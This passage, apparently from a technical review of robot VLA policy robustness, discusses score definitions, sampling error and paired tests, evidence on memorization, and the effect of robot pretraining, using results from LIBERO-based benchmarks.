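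Episodes also take much longer to run than image classifications. Robot results are often based on a few hundred episodes, while ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so chance affects robot scores more.

Robot benchmark suites mostly report success rates rather than error rates. Here $s_0$ is the success rate without perturbation and $s_p$ is the rate with it. The label "ref" marks the same rates for a reference policy.

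| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed success rate | $s_p$ | How often the policy succeeds under perturbation |
| Drop | $s_0 - s_p$ | How many successes the perturbation costs per 100 episodes |
| Retention | $s_p / s_0$ | Perturbed success as a share of clean success |
| Percentage change | $(s_p - s_0)/s_0$ | The same as retention, minus 100% |
| Corruption error | $(1-s_p)/(1-s_p^{\text{ref}})$ | How often the policy fails compared with the reference |
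| Relative corruption error | $(s_0-s_p)/(s_0^{\text{ref}}-s_p^{\text{ref}})$ | How large its drop is compared with the reference's |

Retention also comes from computer vision, where *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) defines the same ratio under the name "relative performance under corruption". The benchmark ranks models by their average performance on corrupted images, but also requires every entry to report clean performance and the ratio.

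Pumacay and colleagues' typical loss of 30 to 50% in THE COLOSSEUM is a percentage change, not a drop in percentage points.

### A worked example from LIBERO-MOR

The first four numeric columns show Chen and colleagues' overall results for LIBERO-MOR. Success rates and retention are in percent, and the drop is in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from these overall results using the corruption-error formulas, with OpenVLA-OFT as the reference.

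| Policy | Clean | Perturbed | Drop | Retention | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 97.00 | 62.68 | 34.32 | 64.62 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50 | 59.50 | 36.00 | 62.30 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| CogACT | 94.00 | 58.33 | 35.67 | 62.06 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.00 | 57.38 | 37.62 | 60.40 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00 | 49.67 | 45.33 | 52.29 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
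| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50 | 48.64 | 43.86 | 52.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| UniVLA | 79.00 | 39.68 | 39.32 | 50.23 | 1.17 | 0.90 |

UniVLA fails in 60.32% of perturbed episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 51.36%, so UniVLA is worse on corruption error, at $60.32/51.36 = 1.17$. But UniVLA's success rate drops less under perturbation, so it is better on relative corruption error, at $39.32/43.86 = 0.90$. OpenVLA-OFT is slightly ahead again on retention.

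The scores rank the policies differently only because the policies have different clean success rates. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both start from 95%, and GR00T-N1.7 did better on every score. UniVLA starts from 79%, so it has fewer successes to lose. In the extreme case, a policy that never succeeds has a drop of zero, the best possible value.

Retention corrects for this, but it becomes unreliable when the clean rate is low. If a policy succeeds in two of 25 clean episodes, one more or one fewer success under perturbation changes its retention by 50 percentage points. Retention also counts episodes that succeed only under perturbation, so UniVLA's retention of 50.23% doesn't mean that it still succeeded in half of the episodes it had completed without perturbation.

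The perturbed success rate is the most useful score for choosing a robot's policy, and OpenVLA-OFT's is nine points higher than UniVLA's. The drop and retention are more useful for judging whether a training method made a policy less sensitive to change, but only when read alongside the clean success rate.

A proper mean corruption error would take the ratio for each of the 22 perturbations and then average the ratios. This gives UniVLA 1.25 instead of 1.17, and a relative score of 0.96 instead of 0.90. Image compression raises both averages. UniVLA fails in 73.5% of episodes with compressed images, compared with 35% for OpenVLA-OFT, a ratio of 2.1. Averaging ratios gives extra weight to perturbations that the reference policy handles well.

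The relative scores therefore depend on the choice of reference. With $\pi_{0.5}$ as the reference, they are 1.18 for UniVLA and 1.36 for OpenVLA-OFT, a much wider gap than 0.96 to 1.00. The relative score can also become unreliable when a perturbation barely lowers the reference policy's success, because the denominator is then close to zero. It turns negative if the perturbation raises success, as some do in robot suites.

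LIBERO-MOR's unexplained gap between clean and perturbed runs affects this comparison too. One way to avoid this problem is to use the episodes with the faintest image noise as the baseline. UniVLA succeeds in 57% of those and OpenVLA-OFT in 64.5%. From this baseline, UniVLA drops 17.3 points and OpenVLA-OFT 15.9, so OpenVLA-OFT has the smaller drop as well as the higher retention. UniVLA's apparent advantage therefore depends on a baseline that may not be comparable with the perturbed runs.

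### Weighting the perturbations

Any overall score is a weighted average, even if nobody chose the weights. Chen and colleagues weight each perturbation equally. Ten of the 22 perturbations affect the images and two affect the physical scene, so images account for 45% of the score and the scene for 9%. This weighting favors a policy that copes well with poor images over one that copes well with errors in its joint readings.

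Weighting the five points in the control loop equally raises UniVLA's retention from 50.2% to 56.0% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 52.6% to 54.3%. UniVLA moves from last place to fifth, ahead of OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA, because its weakest results are on images. CogACT also overtakes TBD-VLA. Perturbed success changes less, and OpenVLA-OFT still leads UniVLA by six points on that measure.

$\pi_{0.5}$ ranks first under both weightings, but it would rank fourth if the suite contained only the ten image perturbations. On those, it succeeds in 56.2% of episodes, compared with 60.9% for TBD-VLA. TBD-VLA would score higher than $\pi_{0.5}$ overall if image perturbations made up more than about two thirds of the score.

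A single perturbation can also affect a summary score. OpenVLA-OFT fails almost every time when irrelevant clauses are added to the instruction. If the score excluded that perturbation, OpenVLA-OFT's retention would be 55.1% and UniVLA's 49.5%, and the gap between them would grow from 2.4 points to 5.6.

No weighting is right for every purpose. Chen and colleagues note that someone whose robot has frequent communication delays should care about different results than someone whose robot works in poor light. Equal weights at least make clear what the average contains, and readers can apply their own weights to the separate results.

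Averages also hide the worst cases. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tests models that estimate one physical quantity from several sensors. Besides average error and relative degradation, it reports the lowest severity at which any sensor fault makes a model no better than always guessing the training average. Every model reached that point under at least one fault. In a similar check on LIBERO-MOR, $\pi_{0.5}$ has the best average but never succeeds under the strongest defocus blur, while GR00T-N1.7 succeeds in at least 16.5% of episodes at every setting.

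### Sampling error

The 95% margin around a measured success rate is about two standard errors on either side. It is widest at a true success rate of 50%, where it comes to the following number of percentage points.

| Episodes | Margin for one rate | Margin for the difference between two policies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 | ±28 | One task and factor in THE COLOSSEUM |
| 200 | ±7 | ±10 | One perturbation at one level in LIBERO-MOR |
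| 1,500 | ±2.5 | ±3.6 | A fixed subset of LIBERO-Plus |

The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends running about 100 episodes on a real robot to report a single rate, which gives a margin of error of ten percentage points.

The last row of the table comes from *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which each policy ran once on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus variants. The baseline, FastWAM, learns to generate future video frames while it learns to act. Replacing video generation with image-feature prediction raised its success rate from 55.31% (833 episodes) to 55.58% (837 episodes), a difference far too small to be meaningful. Another version of the same method reached 64.54% (972 episodes), a gain that chance can't plausibly explain. It was the best of five versions tried on these episodes, so its score is probably a little too high,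 but not by enough to account for its nine-point gain over the baseline.

The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable when the success rate is near 0 or 100%. If a policy fails all 25 episodes, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Jiang and colleagues use in their method for comparing success rates, gives a range of 0 to 13%, so the policy could still succeed one time in eight.

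Running more episodes reduces uncertainty only about the kind of variation they sample. LIBERO-MOR's 13,200 perturbed episodes per policy contain just five starting seeds for each of 40 tasks, so they provide little evidence of how results would differ on other tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* similarly notes that, for unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts. It also notes that THE COLOSSEUM used one training seed per policy. A second training run on the same demonstrations could produce a noticeably different policy, and none of the margins above include this variation.

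Retention has an additional source of error because the clean rate is also an estimate. UniVLA succeeded in 158 of LIBERO-MOR's 200 clean episodes, or 79%. With eight fewer clean successes and the same perturbed results, its clean rate would be 75% and its retention 52.9%, slightly above OpenVLA-OFT's. That four-point drop is within the clean rate's margin of error of about six points. An unlucky clean run therefore makes a policy look more robust, and the ranking of these two policies by retention is uncertain.

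### Comparing policies on identical episodes

Running both policies from the same starting scenes can reduce the error considerably. Most of the information then comes from the episodes on which they disagree. Let $n_{01}$ be the number of episodes that policy A fails and policy B completes, $n_{10}$ the number that A completes and B fails, and $N$ the total. The difference in success rate is

$$\Delta = \frac{n_{01}-n_{10}}{N}, \qquad \text{with standard error} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{n_{01}+n_{10}}{N}-\Delta^2\right)}.$$

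Suppose A completes 120 of 200 episodes and B completes 130. The five-point difference is well within the ten-point margin for separate sets of episodes. But if both run the same episodes, and B succeeds on 14 of A's failures and fails on four of A's successes, the margin is only about four points.

McNemar's exact test assumes that the two policies are equally good, so each of the 18 disagreements is like a coin toss. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. If each policy had the same success rate as before but they disagreed on 50 episodes, split 30 to 20, the probability would be 20%. Readers can't tell which case occurred from the two published averages.

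*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference under usual assumptions, although the number depends on how often the policies disagree. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) uses matched episodes, with 20 tasks and five seeds per task, to measure what each component adds to a robot system. The complete system clearly beats the baseline, by 28 points. The estimates for several individual components have wide intervals, and the paper treats them as supporting evidence only.

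Tiny numerical differences between computers can make even matched runs diverge. In one of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, they changed the images and actions on five of ten LIBERO tasks. Some disagreements between two policies will therefore be noise, which the test allows for.

Two results can differ significantly even when their margins of error overlap. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) warns against the common habit of comparing margins by eye and concluding from overlap that there is no real difference. For example, scores of 55% and 59%, each over 1,506 episodes, have overlapping margins, but the difference is significant in a direct test, even without pairing.

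### Claimed records on LIBERO

Most papers publish only averages, so nobody else can count the disagreements. To work out what the averages alone can establish, Jiang and colleagues considered, for each claimed record, every set of episode outcomes that would produce the two published scores. If all of these sets pass a one-sided paired test at the 5% level, the improvement is provably significant. If none pass, it can't be significant. If only some pass, the averages aren't enough to determine whether it is significant.

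An increase from 97% to 98% on one LIBERO suite, which has 500 episodes, may or may not be significant, depending on which episodes each policy fails. The older policy fails 15 times and the newer one 10 times. In the most favourable case, the newer policy solves five of the 15 failures and fails no new episodes, so the two policies disagree on five episodes. The test statistic is then roughly $5/\sqrt{5} = 2.2$, above the threshold of 1.64. In the least favourable case, the policies fail on completely different episodes, so they disagree on 25 and the statistic is $5/\sqrt{25} = 1.0$, below the threshold.

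If the previous best is 97%, an increase of less than 0.6 points can never be significant, and one of 1.6 points or more always is. Many LIBERO records now fall below the upper limit, so only 19.8% of the claims were provably significant. The share was similar for SimplerEnv (19.7%) but much higher for RoboCasa (53.3%) and RoboTwin 2.0 (73.7%). Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher shares partly to the smaller number of published results on those two benchmarks, which leaves larger gaps between scores.

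The proposed remedy is for researchers to publish the outcome of every episode, which would take little effort. Anyone could then run the paired test and confirm much smaller improvements than the averages allow. For a perturbation suite, readers could also use these records to change the weights or compute a different score.

Scores under perturbation are usually further from the ceiling and further apart, so large differences are easier to establish. The 67-point gap between $\pi_{0.5}$ and X-VLA on shifted targets is clear without a sensitive statistical test, but close rankings, such as TBD-VLA's 0.24-point lead over CogACT in retention, need one.

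### Changes in successful movements

All of these scores treat every success alike. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether perturbations also change how a policy moves when it succeeds. In one example, with the camera moved, $\pi_{0.5}$ drops the bowl, picks it up again and puts it on the plate. LIBERO counts this as an ordinary success.

They ran $\pi_{0.5}$ and another VLA model, VLANeXt, on all the LIBERO-Plus variants, and OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial variants only. For each successful episode, they measured how long it took, how far the hand travelled, how much the gripper opened and closed, and the motion's jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. High jerk can wear out a robot arm. They averaged each measure over a task's successes, calculated the percentage change from that task's unperturbed successes, and took the median over the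 ten tasks in a suite.

The table gives the results for camera changes. All values are percentages, and the last three columns are changes from the unperturbed tasks.

| Suite | Policy | Success rate | Duration | Hand jerk | Gripper movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 69.7 | +22.5 | +24.1 | +37.8 |
| Spatial | VLANeXt | 68.0 | +4.2 | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| Goal | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 73.4 | +12.8 | +9.4 | +38.4 |
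| Goal | VLANeXt | 66.9 | +9.1 | 0.0 | +9.3 |
| Long | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 49.2 | +7.0 | +18.2 | +20.9 |
| Long | VLANeXt | 47.0 | +10.6 | +4.3 | +8.5 |
| Object | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 84.1 | +5.0 | +19.9 | −1.6 |
| Object | VLANeXt | 74.0 | +10.4 | +5.2 | +43.0 |

On Spatial, the two policies succeed about equally often, but the camera change disturbs $\pi_{0.5}$'s movements much more than VLANeXt's. The extra gripper movement suggests repeated attempts to grasp, although it isn't a direct measure of them. VLANeXt isn't steadier in every respect, since its gripper movement rises by 43% on Object.

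Taking longer to complete a task can also lower the success rate, because the robot may run out of time. LIBERO's time limits are long enough to allow for a 22.5% slowdown in many tasks. Some of these slow successes would probably count as failures under the tighter limit in LIBERO-X.

Success and movement are only partly related. Across 63 combinations of policy, suite and perturbation, larger relative losses of success went with larger increases in gripper movement (a rank correlation of 0.56), duration (0.52) and average hand jerk (0.43), but showed almost no relationship with the distance the hand travelled. New lighting usually had very little effect on either movement or success rates. At the other extreme, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 21.1% of episodes with a new starting pose, and its successful episodes had 79.5% more gripper movement.

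These comparisons include only the episodes that each policy completed, which may not be the same ones. A perturbation could even make the successes look smoother. If a policy normally completes some episodes smoothly and others after a fumbled grasp, a perturbation that makes it fail whenever it fumbles leaves only the smooth episodes. Higham and colleagues suggest this as one reason gripper movement varied 28% less for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 21% less for VLANeXt under new lighting on the Goal suite. Less varied movement can therefore be a sign that a policy has become less able to recover.

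More detailed measures can also reduce the number of episodes needed to compare policies. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops tests that evaluate results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. These tests needed up to 70% fewer episodes than a comparison with a fixed number of episodes, and they distinguished policies faster when scoring gave partial credit for progress than when it recorded only success or failure.

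## Whether a collapse shows memorization

Several papers conclude from a collapse in success that a policy had memorized its demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores on LIBERO-PRO to "rote memorization of action sequences and environment layouts". Fei and colleagues refer to memorized positional cues, and *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025) describes policies that keep guiding the hand along memorized trajectories in unfamiliar scenes. However, a policy may fail when something changes whether or not it memorized its demonstrations.

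"Memorization" can mean that a policy replays a recorded arm motion from start to finish, or that it retains only an object's earlier position and uses its cameras for everything else.

### Four other explanations

Each of the other explanations for a collapse calls for its own control.

| Explanation | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is unlike anything in training | A camera angle that no demonstration used | Change only things that already varied in training |
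| The policy lacks necessary information | A heavier pan that looks the same | Supply the information, such as a force reading or a second view |
| The task has become impossible | A target wedged against another object | Run a different policy on the same scenes with the same inputs |
| A setting of the test causes the failure | Too many actions between images | Change the setting and leave the scene and the network alone |

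Even after ruling out all four, the evidence for memorization would still be indirect. Direct evidence would be the gripper closing where the object used to be, or the policy's output matching a particular demonstration.

The first explanation is the hardest to separate from memorization. If the soup can is in the same place in every demonstration, "go to the soup" and "go to that place" fit the data equally well, and a network may learn either. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces such shortcuts to limited variety within each training dataset and large differences between datasets. On this account, the policy learned a simple but wrong rule, which it could do without storing any demonstrations.

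### A small policy with no language encoder

Jiang and colleagues asked how little a policy needs to get a high score. They built a policy with 0.09 billion parameters from a pretrained image encoder and a small network that outputs actions. It wasn't pretrained on robot data and has no language encoder. It receives a learned code for the task number instead of the instruction, so it can tell tasks apart but can't interpret a sentence.

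The table compares it with the best published results. CALVIN scores are tasks completed out of five, and the rest are success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Small policy | Best published |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4 | 98.8 |
| CALVIN, new table scene | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, plain scenes | 60.4 | 95.8 |
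| RoboCasa | 18.8 | 79.2 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | 0.0 | 97.9 |

Jiang and colleagues trained one policy per suite and kept the saved version that scored best on the test itself, which slightly inflates the LIBERO scores. The final versions scored 98.2%, 99.4%, 94.8% and 88.0%. They selected versions this way because LIBERO has no separate validation set and its rules don't prohibit it.

A high LIBERO score therefore doesn't require language understanding, robot pretraining or a large network. Jiang and colleagues add that a high score doesn't rule out general skill, since a capable policy would also score well. The result doesn't show that the small policy replays trajectories, either. The policy may locate the objects in the image and still be unable to follow a new instruction.

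SimplerEnv seems to resist this shortcut, but only when policies train on the usual real-robot demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues also trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each of its four WidowX tasks, using 120 scripted demonstrations per task that started within a few millimetres of the official test positions. Together the four policies succeeded in 91 of 96 episodes. The published result for X-VLA, which has about forty times as many parameters as each of these policies, is 92 of 96.

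### Changes within the training range

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus use scenes outside the training distribution, so Jiang and colleagues object that the performance drops may show only weak generalization rather than memorization. Their own stricter test uses only variations already covered in training.

In CALVIN, the blocks start in varied poses in the three training scenes, but the official test uses a fourth scene and starts them in the same poses every time. Jiang and colleagues drew new starting poses from the training range and changed nothing else.

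| Policy | Tasks completed, official poses | Tasks completed, new poses | All five completed, official | All five completed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 70.9% | 45.9% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 43.1% | 29.6% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 20.9% | 14.5% |

Chance can't explain these drops. X-VLA's loss of 1.03 tasks, for example, has a 95% interval of 0.89 to 1.16. Memorized demonstrations are also an unlikely cause, because the demonstrations contain neither the fourth scene nor a single fixed set of poses. Jiang and colleagues call the cause creeping overfitting, in which models gradually become too well adapted to a popular test. This can happen without the network memorizing anything, for example if researchers keep the designs and saved versions that do best on the official poses.

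The new poses may also simply be harder. Suppose every task in a chain has the same success rate $p$. The average number completed is then

$$p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5.$$

Solving this for the measured averages gives a per-task success rate that falls from about 94% to 85% for X-VLA, from 86% to 78% for GR-1 and from 76% to 69% for RoboFlamingo. These three different policies each lose seven to nine points, as would be expected if the official poses were easier for every policy. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a new policy and choose its final version without consulting the official test. If that policy lost as many points, overfitting to the official poses would not be the cause.

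In a similar test on LIBERO, success rates barely changed. Jiang and colleagues produced new initial states with the benchmark's own generator and ran 10,000 episodes for each of three policies. Success went from 97.8% to 97.2% for Spatial Forcing, 97.3% to 97.6% for SimVLA, and 97.6% to 97.4% for $\pi_{0.5}$. These policies haven't merely memorized the fifty stored starting scenes of each task, but they could still rely on memorized locations because LIBERO's starting positions vary so little.

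Jiang and colleagues altered SimplerEnv's task of stacking a green block on a yellow one. They reversed the two colours in the instruction, started the blocks on top of other blocks instead of on the table, or sampled new positions for the blocks and the arm. All three variations occur in the real-robot training data. For example, 41 demonstrations have the official colour order and 30 have the reverse. The table gives each success rate as a percentage of 288 episodes.

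| Version of the task | CogACT | InternVLA-M1 | DB-MemVLA | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 20.8 | 25.3 | 44.8 | 59.7 |
| Colours reversed | 9.7 | 16.0 | 47.6 | 53.1 |
| Raised blocks | 22.2 | 20.8 | 27.4 | 31.3 |
| New positions | 10.8 | 16.0 | 38.9 | 55.6 |

Success drops most for the two weaker policies when the colours or positions change, and for the two stronger ones when the blocks are higher. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so a policy may have to assume that every block sits on the table. If so, the policy lacks information, and a second camera should restore much of its success.

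X-VLA loses only four points with new positions in the real-robot test, which could be chance, but the version trained on LIBERO collapses when the target moves a few centimetres. The real-robot demonstrations include many block positions, whereas LIBERO's include hardly any. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the collapse comes more from narrow training data than from X-VLA's design.

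### The number of actions between images

Changing the execution horizon, which is a setting of the test, can remove most of an apparent failure to generalize. Ide and colleagues ran five policies on LIBERO-Object with objects in their standard positions and with the target shifted by 4 to 12 centimetres. They used each policy's default horizon first (30 actions for X-VLA, 50 for the rest), then a horizon of ten actions. The gap is the success rate on standard positions minus the rate on shifted targets, in percentage points.

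| Policy | Gap at default horizon | Gap at ten actions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 45.5 | 8.7 | −36.8 |
| SmolVLA-LP | 70.8 | 37.5 | −33.3 |
| SmolVLA | 61.5 | 57.4 | −4.1 |
| X-VLA | 76.8 | 75.7 | −1.1 |
| $\pi_0$ | 61.9 | 74.4 | +12.5 |

The same $\pi_{0.5}$ network handles nearly all of the shifted targets when it receives images more often, so its failures under the default settings don't show that it memorized most of its target positions. One plausible reason for those failures is that a policy executing fifty actions between images cannot correct its aim as the wrist camera gets closer to the object.

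X-VLA's gap between standard and shifted success rates barely changes with the action horizon, so the horizon doesn't explain its failure. $\pi_0$ has a wider gap at ten actions because its standard success rate rose by 16.8 points and its rate on shifted targets rose by only 4.3. The shifted positions are feasible, since VLA-JEPA could handle all of them. On one of the tasks, a scripted controller with access to exact object positions also succeeded in all 15 episodes at each of 21 shifts.

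More frequent images can make a policy fail. In SimplerEnv, Ide and colleagues found that X-VLA succeeded with the WidowX arm in 93.8% of episodes at a horizon of 30, 30.2% at a horizon of 10 and 0% at a horizon of 5. This collapse was as complete as any in LIBERO-PRO, even though the scene had not changed.

### One policy before and after fine-tuning

Another way to control for impossible scenes and missing information is to test one network before and after further training. Ide and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on up to 200 scripted demonstrations of a single task, all from the standard positions. On one task, success from those positions stayed at 100%, while success on shifted targets fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Success on shifted targets fell in all 21 combinations of three tasks and seven training recipes.

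The original network had completed most episodes at these positions with the same cameras, so the scenes were solvable and the images gave enough information. Fine-tuning also recalculated the statistics that scale the joint readings and actions, and putting the new statistics into the original network lowered success by 17 to 48 points. These statistics were not the only cause of the loss, because fine-tuning still lowered success on shifted targets by 47 to 92 points when Ide and colleagues kept the old ones throughout.

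Narrow training had therefore damaged an ability the network already had. The amount of damage depends heavily on the demonstrations. When fine-tuned on LIBERO's own human demonstrations, $\pi_{0.5}$ lost only 6.6 points on average over ten tasks. These results fit the idea that the network came to rely on the demonstrated positions, but Ide and colleagues caution that their controls rule out some explanations without identifying a mechanism.

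### Where the gripper closes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for memorized locations in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, and it is much firmer than the handful of repeated trajectories in LIBERO-PRO. They ran six VLA models on five LIBERO-Object tasks from LIBERO-PRO's position test and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the models closed it almost always at the target's original position. $\pi_{0.5}$ usually did the same, but it reached the moved target in 42 of 200 episodes.

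They then left the objects in place and asked for a different one. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the original task's location. $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-FAST and, in most episodes, $\pi_{0.5}$ went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes. The first three models thus reproduce a memorized location based on how the scene looks, and the others based on the instruction. SmolVLA does follow instructions on LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share one scene, so the cue a model uses also depends on the training data.

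The instruction can influence $\pi_{0.5}$'s actions by two routes. In the first, the network links the object's name to regions of the image and uses those regions to choose its movements. In the second, the instruction directly affects the part of the network that generates actions. Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked each route in turn and counted only episodes in which the moved target was not at another task's usual location.

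| Condition | Episodes (of 200) reaching the moved target |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Image route blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

With the direct route blocked in the original scenes, the policy still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes. Both routes lead to the same place when the object is in its original position, but they conflict once it has moved, and the policy then usually heads for the recalled location. Without any retraining, strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on moved objects in LIBERO-PRO's Object suite from 16.6% to 40.8%.

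A single policy can therefore both store a memorized location and detect where the object is now, so its failure on a moved target doesn't show that it can't detect the object's current location. In $\pi_0$, by contrast, blocking either route produced no reaches to the moved target.

The movements after the reach aren't simply replayed from training either. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) used exact positions to bring the open gripper above a moved target, then let the policy take over. The policy lifted the target in 93.1% of episodes, so its grasping skill works in new places. But it completed the task in only 42.3%, so it often failed to carry or place the object after lifting it.

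### Measuring replay directly

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, tested for memorized motions without relying on failure at all. They trained a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup from different places. They then compared each sequence of actions it produced with the training sequences:

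$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\tau, \tau_1)}{d(\tau_1, \tau_2)},$$

where $\tau$ is the policy's output, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the closest and second-closest training sequences, and $d$ is the average distance between matched points. A score of 1 means an exact replay, and 0.5 means a path halfway between two demonstrations.

The scores were close to 1 for familiar cup positions and stayed close to 1 when unfamiliar objects appeared. When the cup was between training positions, the policy closely followed one of the neighbouring demonstrations instead of blending them. It produced a sequence from the training data even when given a picture of a cat or a dog.

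He and colleagues argue that this kind of memorization is useful. The policy selects a new action sequence each time it receives images, so it can react to changes, and a dense enough set of demonstrations will contain a suitable sequence for most positions. On small datasets, a lookup table that found the nearest training image and returned its actions matched the diffusion policy while using about 1/300 of the computing time. A policy can therefore memorize its motions and still succeed after small changes.

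The finding covers one type of policy trained on very little data, and VLA models train on far more. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) builds a lookup policy for LIBERO that could serve as a comparison. The policy stores about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations, finds those most similar to the current images, joint readings and instruction, and combines the actions that followed them. If a VLA model failed on the same perturbed episodes as this policy and moved similarly in them, that would be good evidence that the two work alike.

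### Sorting the published collapses

These controls don't give one answer for every collapse.

| Collapse | What it supports | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_0$ on LIBERO-PRO's moved objects | Memorized locations | The gripper closes at the old place |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same test | Memorized locations, in part | Blocking the direct route more than doubles reaches to the target |
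| X-VLA on shifted targets | Probably memorized locations | Another policy solves the scenes, and the horizon hardly matters |
| Policies facing a moved outside camera | Weak generalization | Restoring the old view recovers much of the success |
| PerAct under all of THE COLOSSEUM's changes | Weak generalization | Training on the changes recovers most of the success |
| SmolVLA-LP on LIBERO-Plus | Mostly a fault in the test | Removing text added by mistake recovers much of the success |
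| X-VLA on raised blocks | Undecided | One camera may not show the height |
| CALVIN policies with new block poses | Undecided | The new poses may be harder |
| Most policies from a new starting pose | Undecided | Replay and unfamiliar images both predict failure |

The camera results are evidence that these policies do not blindly replay a recorded motion, the crudest form of memorization, because moving the camera would not affect such a policy. Fei and colleagues also found that success falls to almost zero when every image is black. The policies therefore need their images, though some may use them mainly to recognize which familiar scene they are in.

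X-VLA's result on shifted targets is less certain than the LIBERO-PRO results because Zhang, Li and colleagues did not include X-VLA among their six models. Recording where its gripper closes would show whether X-VLA memorized the target's position. Closing at the old position would mean it did, while closing near the shifted target but missing would mean that X-VLA detects the target but isn't accurate enough to grasp it.

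The same measurement would help explain failures when the starting pose changes. A policy's misses should match the hand's starting offset if it replays relative movements, but should depend little on that offset if unfamiliar images confuse it.

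## Whether large-scale pretraining improves robustness

Pretraining on robot data usually makes a policy more robust, but how much depends on the kind of perturbation and on the training that follows. In one comparison of the same network trained with and without pretraining, the average gain under perturbation ranged from 3 to 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning on a single task can remove much of a policy's robustness to moved objects.

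### Three kinds of pretraining

Papers use the word "pretraining" for three different things:

- Web pretraining: a vision-language model learns from images and text before it controls any robot.
- Robot pretraining: the whole policy learns from demonstrations by many robots on many tasks, before it trains on a benchmark's own demonstrations.
- Action pretraining: the part that produces movements learns by itself first. In many VLA models this part is a separate network, which otherwise starts from random values.

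Comparing the scores of published models can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the models also differ in size, cameras and fine-tuning. A wrist camera alone raised OpenVLA-OFT's score by 43 points when the outside camera moved. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores and marks the models without robot pretraining. On LIBERO-Plus, Cosmos Policy scores 82.2% without robot pretraining, while OpenWAM-$\alpha$, which has three times as many parameters, scores 69.2% with it. Cosmos Policy still benefits from another kind of pretraining, since it starts from a network that generates video.

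### TBD-VLA with and without robot data

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2026), in *TBD-VLA*, ran a much better controlled comparison. They built a policy on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with two billion parameters. One version first trained on 160,268 demonstrations from five kinds of robot, and the other skipped that stage. Both were then tested on LIBERO-Plus after training on standard LIBERO demonstrations. These are the success rates in percent:

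| Change | Without robot pretraining | With robot pretraining | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 29.4 | 87.8 | +58.4 |
| Sensor noise | 61.7 | 89.9 | +28.3 |
| Instruction | 52.1 | 77.4 | +25.2 |
| Lighting | 89.4 | 95.8 | +6.4 |
| Layout | 79.0 | 84.4 | +5.4 |
| Background | 88.8 | 88.8 | −0.1 |
| Starting pose | 62.9 | 60.4 | −2.5 |
| Average | 66.2 | 83.5 | +17.3 |

Lee and colleagues don't report the unpretrained version's success rate on standard LIBERO, so some of the gain could come from pretraining making the policy better at the tasks rather than more robust. That can't explain much of the camera gain on the Spatial suite, where the unpretrained version already solves 99.0% of the lighting variants but only 31.6% of the camera variants. The pretrained version solves 99.2% of the camera variants. The text LIBERO-Plus appends to instructions is also unlikely to have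 caused the low camera score, because the unpretrained version does well on the lighting variants, which contain such text too.

General skill probably matters more on the Goal suite, where the unpretrained version solves only 73.0% of the background variants. Pretraining raises this rate by 13.9 points but lowers the corresponding rates on Object and Long by 7.7 and 7.3 points, so the average barely changes. Pretraining also lowers success with new starting poses on Long by 8.4 points, a loss that isn't visible in the average for starting poses.

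The gain in robustness to camera changes makes sense if the pretraining data contain many camera positions, since no fixed rule from image position to arm movement can fit them all. About 44% of the training samples come from DROID, a collection of demonstrations recorded in hundreds of real scenes. The arm's starting pose may vary much less in such data if operators usually begin from a resting position.

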